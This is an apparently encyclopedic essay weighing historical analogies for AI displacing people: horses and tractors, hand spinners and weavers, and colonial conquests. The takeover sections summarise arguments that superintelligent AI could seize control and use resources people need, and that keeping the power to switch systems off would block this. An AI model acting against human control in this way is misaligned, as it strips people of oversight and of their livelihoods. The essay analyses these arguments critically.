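# Historical analogies for AI displacing people: what earlier cases of displaced workers and peoples do and do not show

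## What the comparison claims and how to test it

Historical analogies for AI displacement are predictions about what artificial intelligence will do to humans, based on earlier cases in which a machine, a cheaper competitor or a stronger society displaced workers, animals or a whole people. Displacement means losing a task, a livelihood, land or political control to a rival that does the same thing better or more cheaply, or takes it by force. The AI in question is usually general-purpose, meaning it can do many kinds of work rather than a single task such as weaving or switching telephone calls. Sometimes it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do essentially all the work people do.

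Three such arguments recur, and they point in different directions.

The most familiar argument, the re-employment argument, is that displaced workers will find new work because they always have. City Journal's *Why We Shouldn't Panic About AI* gives a strong version of it. Machines cut costs, lower costs raise real incomes, people buy more, and businesses hire to meet the demand. The article concludes that, if history is a guide, the new jobs will far outnumber those that existed before. Han (2026), in *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work*, takes a similar view of the past and expects AI to let individuals create their own employment. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, is more careful in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026). He also sees a history of widely shared gains in the long run, but he warns of deep disruption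 before they arrive and calls the track record of efforts to help workers through such transitions "not encouraging".

Andy Jones makes a gloomier argument in *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025. Engines improved steadily for two centuries, he argues, but their equivalence with horses came suddenly, and they replaced most American horses within a few decades. He finds the same pattern in chess. By his figures, computers gained 50 points a year on the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score. A grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% of them ten years later.

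The Elo formula shows why a steady gain can look sudden. A player who leads by *d* points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which hardly changes while the gap is large and changes quickly as the gap closes. Jones's numbers are imprecise, because going from 90% to 10% takes a swing of about 760 points, which would take fifteen years at his rate, not ten, but his general argument still holds.

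Jones then describes his own job. He was one of the first researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and in 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new hires. In December Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, people were bringing Jones 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. He estimates that it did so at a thousandth of his cost. He hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects "a lot less".

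The takeover argument is more about power than jobs. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI and posted on the web forum LessWrong, lists cases in which a stronger party took control of a weaker one, such as Cortés in Mexico and the British in Australia. It treats them as precedents for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On this view, human preferences would stop mattering even if the AI had no ill will toward people, because people could no longer enforce them.

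The choice of analogy nearly determines the conclusion. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, comparing AI with nuclear technology leads Makrehchi (2025) to containment and liability. Comparing it with the Industrial Revolution leads him to skills, infrastructure and competition policy, and comparing it with personal computers and the internet leads him to expect a few large producers and very wide access. He thinks all three comparisons hold at once. That may well be right, but someone still has to say which one applies to what.

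### Four things a person can lose

Much of the confusion comes from the word "displaced", which covers at least four different losses: a task, an occupation, all the value of one's labour, and control over land and government. Losing one does not necessarily mean losing the next.

A task is one piece of a job. Cash machines took over much of the counting and handing out of money, and yet, according to ScienceAlert's *The Real AI Risk Isn't Mass Unemployment, Economist Warns*, the number of American bank tellers rose by 10% over the thirty years in which the machines spread. Branches needed fewer tellers each, so they became cheaper to open, and banks opened more of them. (The reprieve had an end. Banking by phone is now cutting branch staff steeply.)

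British farming shows that an occupation, meaning a whole line of work, can shrink greatly while the country's labour keeps its value. About a third of British workers farmed in 1800 and about 1% work in agriculture now, yet British unemployment was 5.1% when ScienceAlert made the comparison. These figures compare populations two centuries apart, so they don't show what happened to individual farmhands.

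The third loss is when a person's labour loses its value altogether, because nobody will pay a living wage for anything they can do. People in this position can still have a political voice, as pensioners do when they vote without earning wages. Barr describes a "jobless boom" in which AI leaves a large share of the population essentially unemployable, and says society would have to rethink the safety net so that the gains are shared. He assumes that people with no labour to sell would still have a say in how a government divides the proceeds.

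People can also lose control over land and government first, while their work is still valuable to those who take control. When European states divided Africa among themselves, they took over its government and extracted its people's labour.

Separating the four losses shows how far each argument reaches. In those six months, Claude took over one of Jones's tasks, and he notes that answering questions was only part of his job. To share the fate of the horses, he would have to lose his occupation and then every other occupation he might enter, and the talk offers little evidence for either step. Even if City Journal's re-employment argument is right about the number of jobs, nothing follows about who will govern. The losses may still be connected, since people whose work nobody needs could find their political rights harder to defend, but that claim needs its own evidence.

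### "Less capable" at what?

Both the horse argument and the takeover argument rely on one party being less capable than another. "Less capable" is defensible only if it means less able at the activity through which the two compete, at a given time and place, and does not refer to innate ability or worth.

Who has the advantage depends on time and place. The grandmaster in Jones's chess example may have played just as well in 2010 as in 2000, but the opponent had changed. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes a Portuguese advantage in ships, cannon and navigation, which mattered along coasts and at narrow sea passages but did not mean the Portuguese could farm or govern better inland.

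The comparison also needs care because colonial writers justified Europeans' seizure of land by claiming that the people who lived there were inferior by nature. They treated one side's advantage in weapons or organisation at a particular time as evidence that the other side's minds were permanently inferior.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* makes no such claim about the conquered, but it does shift from one kind of advantage to another. It attributes Pizarro's success in Peru to coordination and ruthlessness, helped by disease and a civil war, and then draws a lesson about a "cognitively superior" system, though nothing in its account involves superior cognition. The case may still be a useful precedent for what a small, well-placed force can do, but it is a weaker one for what greater intelligence can do.

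### Substitutes, complements and new tasks

The cases about work can be explained mostly with three terms from economics. A substitute replaces a worker's contribution, while a complement makes that contribution more valuable. New tasks are kinds of work that a technology creates, directly or through the growth it brings, and displaced workers may be hired to do them.

One machine can both substitute for and complement the same person. The cash machine substituted for tellers at counting money and complemented them at giving advice, which became a larger part of their job. AI has had a similar role in radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, recommended that the world stop training radiologists because machines were overtaking people at analysing images. He was forecasting the future of a whole occupation from one of its tasks. Ten years later, ScienceAlert reports that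 American demand for radiologists is at a record high, because each radiologist can treat more patients with AI reading images.

Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and David Autor, Han describes total employment as the balance of two forces. Through the "displacement effect", automation replaces people in particular tasks. Through the "reinstatement effect", new tasks arise in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning that people give up less other output by doing them than machines would. In Han's example, accounting software displaced manual bookkeepers and raised demand for analysts and auditors who could interpret the figures.

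Han holds that creation has outweighed destruction so far, but nothing in the framework guarantees that this will continue, and he says the challenge is to make reinstatement strong enough. One reason to expect the balance to shift is that, as Barr points out, earlier automation handled routine tasks that somebody could write explicit rules for, whereas AI models learn from examples and can take on work that nobody knows how to codify. Even so, Barr judged in February 2026 that the research up to then fitted gradual adoption best, with early signs of harm to young workers in some exposed occupations.

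### A test for the analogies

Philosophers of science have studied at length what separates a sound analogy from a merely striking one. In 1966, Mary Hesse set analogies out as a table with one column for the known case (the source) and one for the case in question (the target). Horizontal relations in the table are similarities between the two cases, and vertical relations are causal links within one case, such as a feature of the source that produced a particular outcome.

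Counting horizontal similarities, as people who argue from history tend to do, can be badly misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, while Mars 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica, but ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because the cold that Antarctica and present-day Mars share makes life less likely.

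Hesse therefore required more than resemblance. The source and target must share observable properties, the vertical relations (those between features within each case) must be causal, and the target must not have been shown to lack the source's essential properties and causes. In a 2010 book, Paul Bartha starts from the vertical relations and sets two conditions. The first, "prior association", is a clear connection within the source between the shared features and the outcome. The second, "potential for generalization", is some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

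For historical cases, these conditions reduce to four questions:

1. What was the outcome, and for whom?
2. What mechanism produced it?
3. Is that mechanism present in the new case?
4. Which differences would block it?

The discovery that meperidine relieves pain is a small example. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against muscle spasm when he saw that meperidine made the tails of mice curl into an S. Until then, only morphine had been known to do that. The outcome in the source was pain relief in patients who took morphine, and the mechanism was some action of the drug on the body. Schaumann could not observe this mechanism directly, but he had two signs of it, the curled tail and a chemical structure similar to morphine's. Meperidine had both signs, so it probably had the mechanism too. A difference in the colour of the powder would not have affected this inference,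 but it would have failed if the body broke meperidine down before it could relieve pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that meperidine does relieve pain.

Hesse's causal condition has a well-known counterexample. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers the condition too strict. But Franklin ended his list by calling for the experiment, and Schaumann could experiment on mice. Nobody can rerun an economy or a conquest to check a guess, so for displacement it seems wise to keep asking for a causal mechanism.

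The four questions are a checklist and cannot prove anything. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema, and which differences matter has to be settled case by case. Even the first question needs care. Makrehchi lists the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, among upheavals that existing systems "absorbed". That may be a fair description of European states and markets, but it is hard to accept for the peoples of the Americas.

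How strong an analogy needs to be also depends on what it is meant to establish. Showing that an idea deserves investigation takes much less than showing that a conclusion is probable. City Journal makes a forecast, so it has to meet the higher standard. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* aims to show that worries about superintelligence follow patterns already seen in the world. A list of precedents can show this, even if it is open to the charge of selection on the outcome (choosing cases because they ended in displacement), but it can't show how likely those worries are to come true.

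Put through the four questions, the three arguments look like this:

| | Re-employment | Horses | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past outcome | Total employment grew after earlier waves of machines | Engines replaced most American horses | Small forces gained control of much larger societies |
| Proposed mechanism | Cheaper goods raise incomes and demand, and people do the new tasks | A steadily improving substitute becomes good enough and cheaper | Advantages in force, coordination or information let one side seize key positions |
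| What must hold for AI | People remain the better or cheaper choice for enough of the new tasks | AI overtakes people in their present work and in the work they could move to | AI systems gain comparable advantages and use them against human control |
| What would block it | AI does the new tasks as well | People move to other work, or live on property and public support | People keep the power to restrict the systems or switch them off |

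The re-employment argument and the horse argument depend on the same unknown: whether, after machines take over people's current work, employers would still rather hire people for enough other work. The takeover argument does not depend on this, because a society could have full employment and still lose control of its government.

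## Horses and engines in the United States, 1910–1960

In 1910 American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, and these animals provided most of the power on farms of every kind. By 1960 fewer than 3 million were left, and tractors provided 97% of the pulling power. Andy Jones based his talk on this collapse, and economists have argued about it since the 1960s. They also have to explain why engines made more work for horses for most of the nineteenth century.

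### When engines needed horses

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Engines took about a century to reach transport, in steamships and locomotives. They did eventually make horses obsolete, as someone could have predicted in 1712, but Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* points out that farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later.

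By then, canals had made haulage more efficient, yet the overall demand for horses had held steady or grown. A horse can move about fifty times as much weight by towing a boat as by pulling a cart, so some people expected canals to leave many haulage horses idle. But cheaper transport led people to send far more goods.

Railways were a harder test because locomotives didn't need horses. Coaches that competed directly with a railway soon disappeared. Between Liverpool and Manchester, their number fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to only one in 1833. But horses still carried passengers and freight to and from stations, and these short trips increased as rail traffic grew. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

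The railway companies themselves used many horses. The historian David Edgerton (2008) notes that in 1924 the London, Midland and Scottish, Britain's largest railway, had 10,000 locomotives and 10,000 horses, but only about 1,000 motor vehicles.

The United States followed a similar course. Ann Norton Greene argues in *Horses at Work* (reviewed in The Wilson Quarterly's *Animal Power*, 2009) that steam engines were so hard to move that they needed millions of horses to complement them. American Heritage describes New York streets full of heavy freight teams and single-horse wagons delivering ice and milk. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) puts the number of horses in the country at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. The human population also grew about sixfold, from 17 million to 106 million, so there was still roughly one horse for every four people.

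Locomotives replaced horses over long distances but increased the need for them over short ones, and the increase was larger than the loss. That could last only while engines were too heavy, or too dependent on rails, to make the short trips.

### Trucks, then tractors

The petrol engine ended that arrangement, first in the towns. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, give the fullest account of the numbers. There were 3.45 million horses off the farms in 1910, an estimated 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. Microsoft's *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job* describes how horses left one Brooklyn fire company. On 20 December 1922 they pulled its steam engine to Borough Hall, where a motorised one was waiting to replace it.

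Farms changed more slowly because early tractors could do only part of a horse's work. The huge tractors of the 1900s could plough, harrow and drive other machines by a belt, but they could not work between rows of growing crops or power towed equipment. Manufacturers removed these limits one at a time. Henry Ford's Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, came out in 1917, and in January 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor, able to cultivate among row crops. It was also one of the first with a power take-off, a shaft that carries engine power to towed equipment. Rubber tyres arrived in 1932 and made tractors good at hauling. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them.

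The figures below come from Olmstead and Rhode. Horsepower here means pulling power.

| Year | Draft animals (million horsepower) | Tractors (million horsepower) | Tractors' share of power | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% | 3.6% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% | 13.5% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 23.1% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% | 46.9% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% | 72.3% (1959) |

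For a long time many farmers used both tractors and draft animals. In 1940 about 19% of farms had tractors as well as horses or mules, and fewer than 5% had tractors but neither horses nor mules. Farmers kept horses partly because tractors still couldn't do every job, and partly because horses became cheaper as tractors spread. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915, which kept horses competitive for a while, especially in the South. Tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took as trade-ins to southern buyers to reduce the local supply.

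The number of horses finally fell because breeders chose to raise fewer colts. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a colt. When the ratio is below one, buying a grown horse is cheaper than raising one. They find that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio cut the number of colts per horse by roughly 7 to 9%. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade after 1915. By 1931 breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the population. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

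### Did 90% of the horses vanish in twenty years?

The power of draft animals on American farms fell by 53% between 1930 and 1950. Because the estimates of power rest on counts of animals, the number of animals probably fell by about the same proportion. These figures don't support Jones's statement that 90% of American horses disappeared in those two decades. Even per person, animal power fell by only 62%, as the population grew from about 123 million to 151 million.

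Another estimate puts the horse population in 1950 at 70% below its peak. Olmstead and Rhode date the peak on farms to 1918, at 26.7 million horses and mules, so a 70% fall would leave about 8 million. A 90% fall from 1930 to that level would require about 80 million in 1930, three times the 1918 peak.

The number of horses on farms fell by about 90% between 1918 and 1960. In towns, a fall of that size took only fifteen years, from 1910 to 1925, if the estimates for those years are comparable. Most horses had about four decades, rather than the two that Jones says they had and hopes people will get.

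His claim that the change was sudden is better supported, at least for investment. The number of working-age animals peaked at 20.7 million in 1923. By then breeding had already fallen below replacement, and by the mid-1920s horses usually made up only 15 to 30% of investment in new farm power. Horses work for many years, so anyone watching the total would have noticed the change late. The same could happen in an occupation where employers keep their current staff but stop hiring.

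Jones's comparison with chess fits less well. In chess, a single rating predicts who will win. Steam engines also improved on a single scale, the share of the fuel's heat they turned into useful work. DeLong's *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* gives this share as 0.5% in about 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% by 1850 and 20% by 1900. But nobody could have predicted from those percentages what would happen to farm horses, because that depended on whether a machine could get between rows of maize without crushing them, which took a different design.

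### Leontief's forecast

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses long before Jones did. In 1966, when the decline of the horse was recent, he used the comparison to show what technology might do to people. He returned to the subject in *Scientific American* in 1982, when American unemployment was above 10%, and described a "chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next.

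American unemployment has since stayed below its 1982 peak, except for a few months during the 2020 pandemic. The typical full-time worker's pay, adjusted for inflation, has grown since 1979, though only modestly. Most economists came to regard the horse analogy as another failed prediction.

It failed as a forecast about the technology of his time. It is less clear whether the analogy also failed, because the computers of 1982 could do very little of what people do at work. Some forecasts about horses were also premature. In 1831 an owner of a British coach service foresaw "annihilation" for his trade. He was right about coaches that ran beside the railways, but horses in general did well for another seventy years. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, in an interview with the Hoover Institution, says that people who worried about railways and canals were right in the long run but wrong about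 how easily machines could replace horses.

However, people can defend any failed forecast by saying it was early. The horse analogy is of little use unless those who draw it can explain what would cause the predicted displacement. The most plausible cause is a machine that takes over new work as well as existing work, as trucks did when they took over the short trips that railways had created for horses.

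### Comparative advantage and the upkeep threshold

Economists who think that people cannot become obsolete usually appeal to comparative advantage. Even a party that is worse at every task gives up less other output than its rival to do at least one of them, unless it is worse by the same ratio at all of them. Albrecht cites the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, who use this idea to argue that this time is not different.

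Horses had a comparative advantage too. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

Suppose a farmer owns one of each and has 3 acres to plough every day. Any time left over goes to hauling for other people.

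- If the tractor ploughs all 3 acres, it uses three-fifths of its day and has time to haul 20 ton-miles.
- If the horse ploughs 1 acre and the tractor 2, the tractor has time to haul 30 ton-miles.

The horse is therefore worth 10 ton-miles of hauling a day to the farmer, even though it never leaves the field. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, that is $1.00 a day.

The optimists' argument is correct so far, but it leaves out the cost of keeping the horse. Suppose food, stabling and care cost 80 cents a day. This is the upkeep threshold, the value a worker or animal must produce to cover the cost of keeping it alive and equipped. The horse earns $1.00 a day, so it is worth keeping. Then more trucks and tractors come into use, and the price of hauling falls to 5 cents a ton-mile. The horse still ploughs an acre a day and has the same comparative advantage in ploughing as before. But it now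 earns the farmer 50 cents a day, which is below the 80-cent threshold, so the farmer sells it.

If hauling pays *p* per ton-mile and upkeep costs *u* a day, this farmer keeps a horse that hauls 10 ton-miles a day only while 10*p* is greater than *u*. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do if it has one, but not whether that job pays enough to cover its upkeep.

A better machine can make the weaker worker more productive. If an improved tractor could haul 100 ton-miles or still plough only 5 acres in a day, each acre the horse ploughed would free the tractor to haul 20 ton-miles, twice as many as before. The horse would be worth more as long as the price of hauling fell by less than half. With AI, too, people could become more productive but earn less if the price of what they produce fell far enough.

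How far the price falls depends largely on what it costs to add another machine. Factories could build tractors much faster than mares could produce foals, and copying software is faster still.

### Why cheaper feed did not save them

Feed also became cheaper, which makes the outcome more puzzling. A farm horse needed the crop from about three acres a year, and in 1915 the country's horses and mules took up about 93 million acres of cropland. Each animal that a tractor replaced freed land for other crops. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, so tractors were reducing how much a horse's work had to be worth to cover its feed.

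One answer is that feed was only part of the cost. Someone also had to house, clean and harness the horse, and the tractor did not make that labor cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode quote official estimates that American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses in 1944 and 109 million in 1960. Suppose half of the 80 cents in the example goes on feed, and the price of feed halves. Upkeep falls to 60 cents, but the horse earns only 50.

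Farmers also had to feed a horse every day, whether or not it worked, while an idle tractor burned no fuel. Speed mattered too, because a farmer had only so many days in which to plough, and a tractor could cover more ground in them. Olmstead and Rhode point out that a farmer who could work more land might earn more with a tractor even if each acre cost more to plough. Studies from the 1910s found that many tractor buyers later rented or bought more land, and those who did added 120 to 140 acres on average.

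None of these explanations has been shown to account for most of the fall. The cost of care looks the most important for the comparison with people. If AI made food cheap but left housing expensive, the cost of living might fall more slowly than wages. If it made nearly everything people need cheaper, the income they need to live on would fall much further than the cost of keeping a horse did, and the analogy would be weaker.

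### Did horses do only one kind of work?

In *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, Horton accepts that horses lost their jobs when they became worth less than their feed, but he thinks the usual explanation is wrong. He attributes the loss to extreme specialisation. Horses could push and pull, and when something else did that better, there was no other work for them. He sees low-paid workers as the opposite case, because their jobs mix physical, mental and social skills and there are many similar jobs they could do.

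Horton gives the example of a delivery driver earning about $16.40 an hour. If driving jobs disappeared, the driver could try office work, customer service, warehouse work, construction or repairs, and displaced drivers would spread across so many occupations that they would not lower wages much in any of them. Horton argues that accountants are the workers most like horses, because they would lose a great deal if accounting jobs disappeared, since other jobs with similar pay require long retraining.

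The tractor itself gives this argument some support, because it displaced people as well as horses. By 1960, on Olmstead and Rhode's estimate, it had saved the labour of about 1.7 million workers, which accounts for 27% of the decline in farm employment since 1910. Displaced farm workers could look for a job in a factory, a shop or an office. Displaced horses could not. (How well those workers did is another matter, which totals like these can't settle.)

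But the driver is safe only if there are still other jobs to move to. Horton wrote when even accounting seemed to him far from automation, and several jobs on his list, such as customer service and general office work, are mostly done with words and records. His argument works well for a machine that can only drive, but less well for general-purpose AI, which could take over many of the driver's other options at about the same time. Horses were also more versatile than he allows. They moved from long-distance coaches to station deliveries and kept ploughing throughout, until engines became versatile too and left them without other work.

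### Tools, ownership and spending

Another argument is that people, unlike horses, can use tools. A farmer whose crop falls in price can use a tractor to grow far more of it. On this view, the new technology and investment that AI brings will raise what a person can produce, as earlier technology and investment did.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because horses did benefit from people's investments. Canals multiplied the load a horse could move by fifty, and railways created more work for horses than they eliminated. Investment helped horses as long as the best way to do the job included a horse. Once a tractor could do the whole job, farmers put their money into tractors. People are much better at adopting tools than horses were, but their wages still depend on whether tools that need a person keep improving fast enough relative to systems that don't.

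Tractors displaced horses even though their advantage varied by task. For decades they were good at ploughing and useless among growing crops. Their advantage also varies in the worked example, where a tractor is worth five horses at ploughing and ten at hauling. The tractor's history therefore contradicts a further distinction that some economists draw between horses and people. They take engines to have been close to perfect substitutes for horses, better by about the same ratio at everything. They consider AI an imperfect substitute for people, since it may be a thousand times better at one task and only twice as good at another.

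A stronger difference is that people own the machines and will receive the income from them, while horses owned nothing. That income could support people whose labour no longer pays, provided they own enough or governments share it out. This is a reason to expect people to survive the loss of their wages, but it is little evidence of whether they will lose them.

It does matter for wages that owners spend their income and may spend it on one another's work, whereas horses never bought anything from other horses. Albrecht builds his case on this difference. He argues that when AI makes something cheaper, people spend the savings elsewhere, so labour demand could reach zero only if all that money went to things with no human work anywhere in their supply chains. He supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy and that the remaining 15% of spending goes to things such as elder care, surgery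 and live performance, which are at least 30% human labour. Labour would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all spending.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends entirely on the 15% and the 30%, which Albrecht assumes. Workers could also still face a lot of hardship. If their share of spending fell from about 60% now to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep their total pay unchanged. Albrecht himself says this would not be utopia.

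His definition of a horse-like collapse is also too strict, because horses never met it. A survey at the start of 1999 found 5.3 million horses in the United States, more than in 1960, nearly all kept for recreation. Some demand survived for uses where only a horse would do. Demand for human performers and carers may well survive in the same way, but it is unclear how many people it would employ, and at what pay.

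Albrecht's best evidence is that richer people have so far shifted their spending towards services that use a lot of human labour. He cites research attributing over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. He also reports experiments in which being the only buyer raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-made art by 21%. He contrasts this evidence with Philip Trammell's argument that AI will keep inventing new goods that compete for the same money. Trammell gives the example of Coca-Cola, whose original drink once had half the American soda market and now has less than a fifth, although many people still like it. Past spending can't settle which of them is right, because the new goods Trammell expects do not exist yet.

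### Who decided how many horses there were?

Owners controlled how many horses were born. In 1920, only 1.5% of American farms had a stallion, and most male horses were geldings. When horses became unprofitable, breeders bred fewer of them, so the loss of work soon reduced their population. Employers do not control how many children people have, and workers who lose their jobs remain part of the population, usually with a family, some savings and a vote.

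The 90% fall in the number of horses on the graph is therefore evidence about demand for their work, but not about how many people would be alive, or how they would live, if demand for human work fell as far.

Lowenstein draws a darker lesson from the owners' control. In his Hoover Institution interview, he says that people were fond of horses but would not give up vast areas of land forever to feed them. He expects an AI with its own goals to face the same incentive and to use resources that people need, even if it has nothing against them. Some evidence supports both parts of his account of the horses and suggests that affection slowed their decline but did not prevent it. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, and federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940.

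But his conclusion would apply to people only if AI controlled the land, as the horses' owners did. Because horses never controlled it, their history can show what happens to a dependent group when it stops being useful, but not how a group that owns property and runs governments might become dependent.

### Coal or horse?

In March 2026 the journalist Annie Lowrey suggested in *The Atlantic* that workers ask themselves whether they are coal or a horse. DeLong, whom she interviewed, explains that better steam engines were bad for horse breeders but good for coal miners. James Watt defined the horsepower to show mill and mine owners how many animals his steam engine would replace. Better engines needed less coal for the same work, but steam power became so cheap that people used far more of it, and coal consumption rose. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this, now called the Jevons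 effect, in *The Coal Question* in 1865.

Whether cheaper work raises employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose 100 bookkeepers serve 100 clients, and software then lets each serve two. If pay is the only cost and competition makes firms pass on the whole saving, the price halves. At an elasticity of *e*, the number of clients becomes 100 × 2^*e*, and half that many bookkeepers are needed.

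| Elasticity | Clients | Bookkeepers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

If wages are the whole cost, employment rises when the elasticity of demand is above one and falls when it is below one. Preserving jobs requires a higher elasticity when wages are only part of the cost. If wages make up half the price, for example, doubling each bookkeeper's output lowers the price by only a quarter. The number of clients still has to double to keep the same number of bookkeepers employed, which requires an elasticity of about 2.4.

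The calculation also assumes that each client still needs some of a bookkeeper's time. The equivalent assumption stopped being true for horses. Between 1910 and 1960, the total pulling power on American farms rose more than fourfold on about the same area of harvested cropland, while the part that came from animals fell by 85%. Farmers used far more power once it became cheap, as Jevons would have expected, but the additional power came from tractors.

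DeLong expects software engineers, analysts and some doctors to resemble coal more than horses in the short to medium run, because AI makes them more productive and widens the range of work they can do. Over longer periods, he thinks workers doing any set of tasks can be displaced as horses were, as people get enough of the product and machines learn to do the remaining work. The answer to Lowrey's question may therefore be different for the same worker ten years later. Albrecht cites James Bessen's finding that textiles followed this pattern. Power looms cut the labour needed for each yard of cloth, but employment still rose for decades, until people had bought about as much cloth as they wanted.

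## Hand spinners and weavers in Britain and India, 1770–1860

The British cotton industry seems to fit the pattern Bessen found, in which employment keeps rising for decades after the machines arrive. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reproduces the figures below from a 1910 study by the statistician G. H. Wood.

| Year | Factory workers (thousands) | Hand-loom weavers (thousands) | Total (thousands) |
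|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 60 | 108 | 168 |
| 1806 | 90 | 184 | 274 |
| 1820 | 126 | 240 | 366 |
| 1833 | 208 | 213 | 421 |
| 1850 | 331 | 40 | 371 |
| 1862 | 452 | 3 | 455 |

The total nearly tripled even as the hand weavers disappeared, and it leaves out the women who spun by hand at home. Spinning machines destroyed hand spinning from about 1770 and, for a time, made weavers prosperous. Then power looms destroyed hand weaving too. British mills also sold yarn and cloth in India, where spinners and weavers faced the same competition without the factory jobs that came with it in Britain.

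### The hand spinners

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. It took about 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule in 1780, and about 300 with a power-assisted mule in 1795.

Hand spinning was probably the largest occupation in Britain outside farming. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that spinning employed about 700,000 people in 1770, or 8% of the population, nearly all of them women and children. They spun wool and flax as well as cotton, often in the months when there was no farm work.

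Some displaced spinners became weavers, but weaving had far too few places for most of them. Burnette notes that one hand-loom weaver could use the yarn of as many as ten spinners. The number of cotton hand weavers rose by 132,000 between 1788 and 1820, so even if former spinners had taken every new place, they would have made up less than a fifth of Schneider's 700,000. Histories of technology nevertheless often treat this case as painless. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote in 1919 that growing trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners, mainly into weaving, and Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* still gives a similar account.

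The new mill jobs were also far from many hand spinners. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, describe women spinning in villages all over Britain, while mills clustered first along fast rivers and later in factory towns. Mill work paid perhaps twice as much as hand spinning in the 1790s, but a farm labourer's wife in East Anglia could not easily get to it. By 1851 the new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys.

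Nobody collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider compares what observers wrote about local work. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young found spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes what work women could get. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work and 14% reported none. Of Young's places that Schneider could match to the later survey, more than 40% had spinning in Young's time. None reported it in 1834, and half had little or irregular work for women.

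This is good evidence of a large loss, though not of its exact size. Demand for labour on arable farms was falling at the same time, so some of the women would have been short of work anyway. Parishes answering questions about poverty may also have overstated the hardship, but several mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

The damage was easy to overlook because women who lost their income from spinning usually became dependants of a husband or father. Humphries and Schneider argue that many families came to rely on a man's wage before men's wages could support a family, and that parishes paid part of the difference in poor relief. They think this helped create the "male breadwinner" family, which historians more often explain as a choice.

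### The weavers' golden age

The mills produced far more yarn than existing weavers could use, so merchants competed for weavers, whose pay rose. People could learn the work quickly and do it at home, and thousands took it up. By some accounts, weavers in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, puts the best years somewhat later, from 1793 to 1814, and estimates that weavers then earned two or three times as much as a labourer.

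Allen argues that this prosperity brought the power loom into use. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful design in 1803, but it was slow. Allowing for stoppages, its shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could compete because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and paid the women who worked it less than hand weavers earned. A separate machine that coated the yarn with flour paste also saved enough preparation that one weaver could mind two looms.

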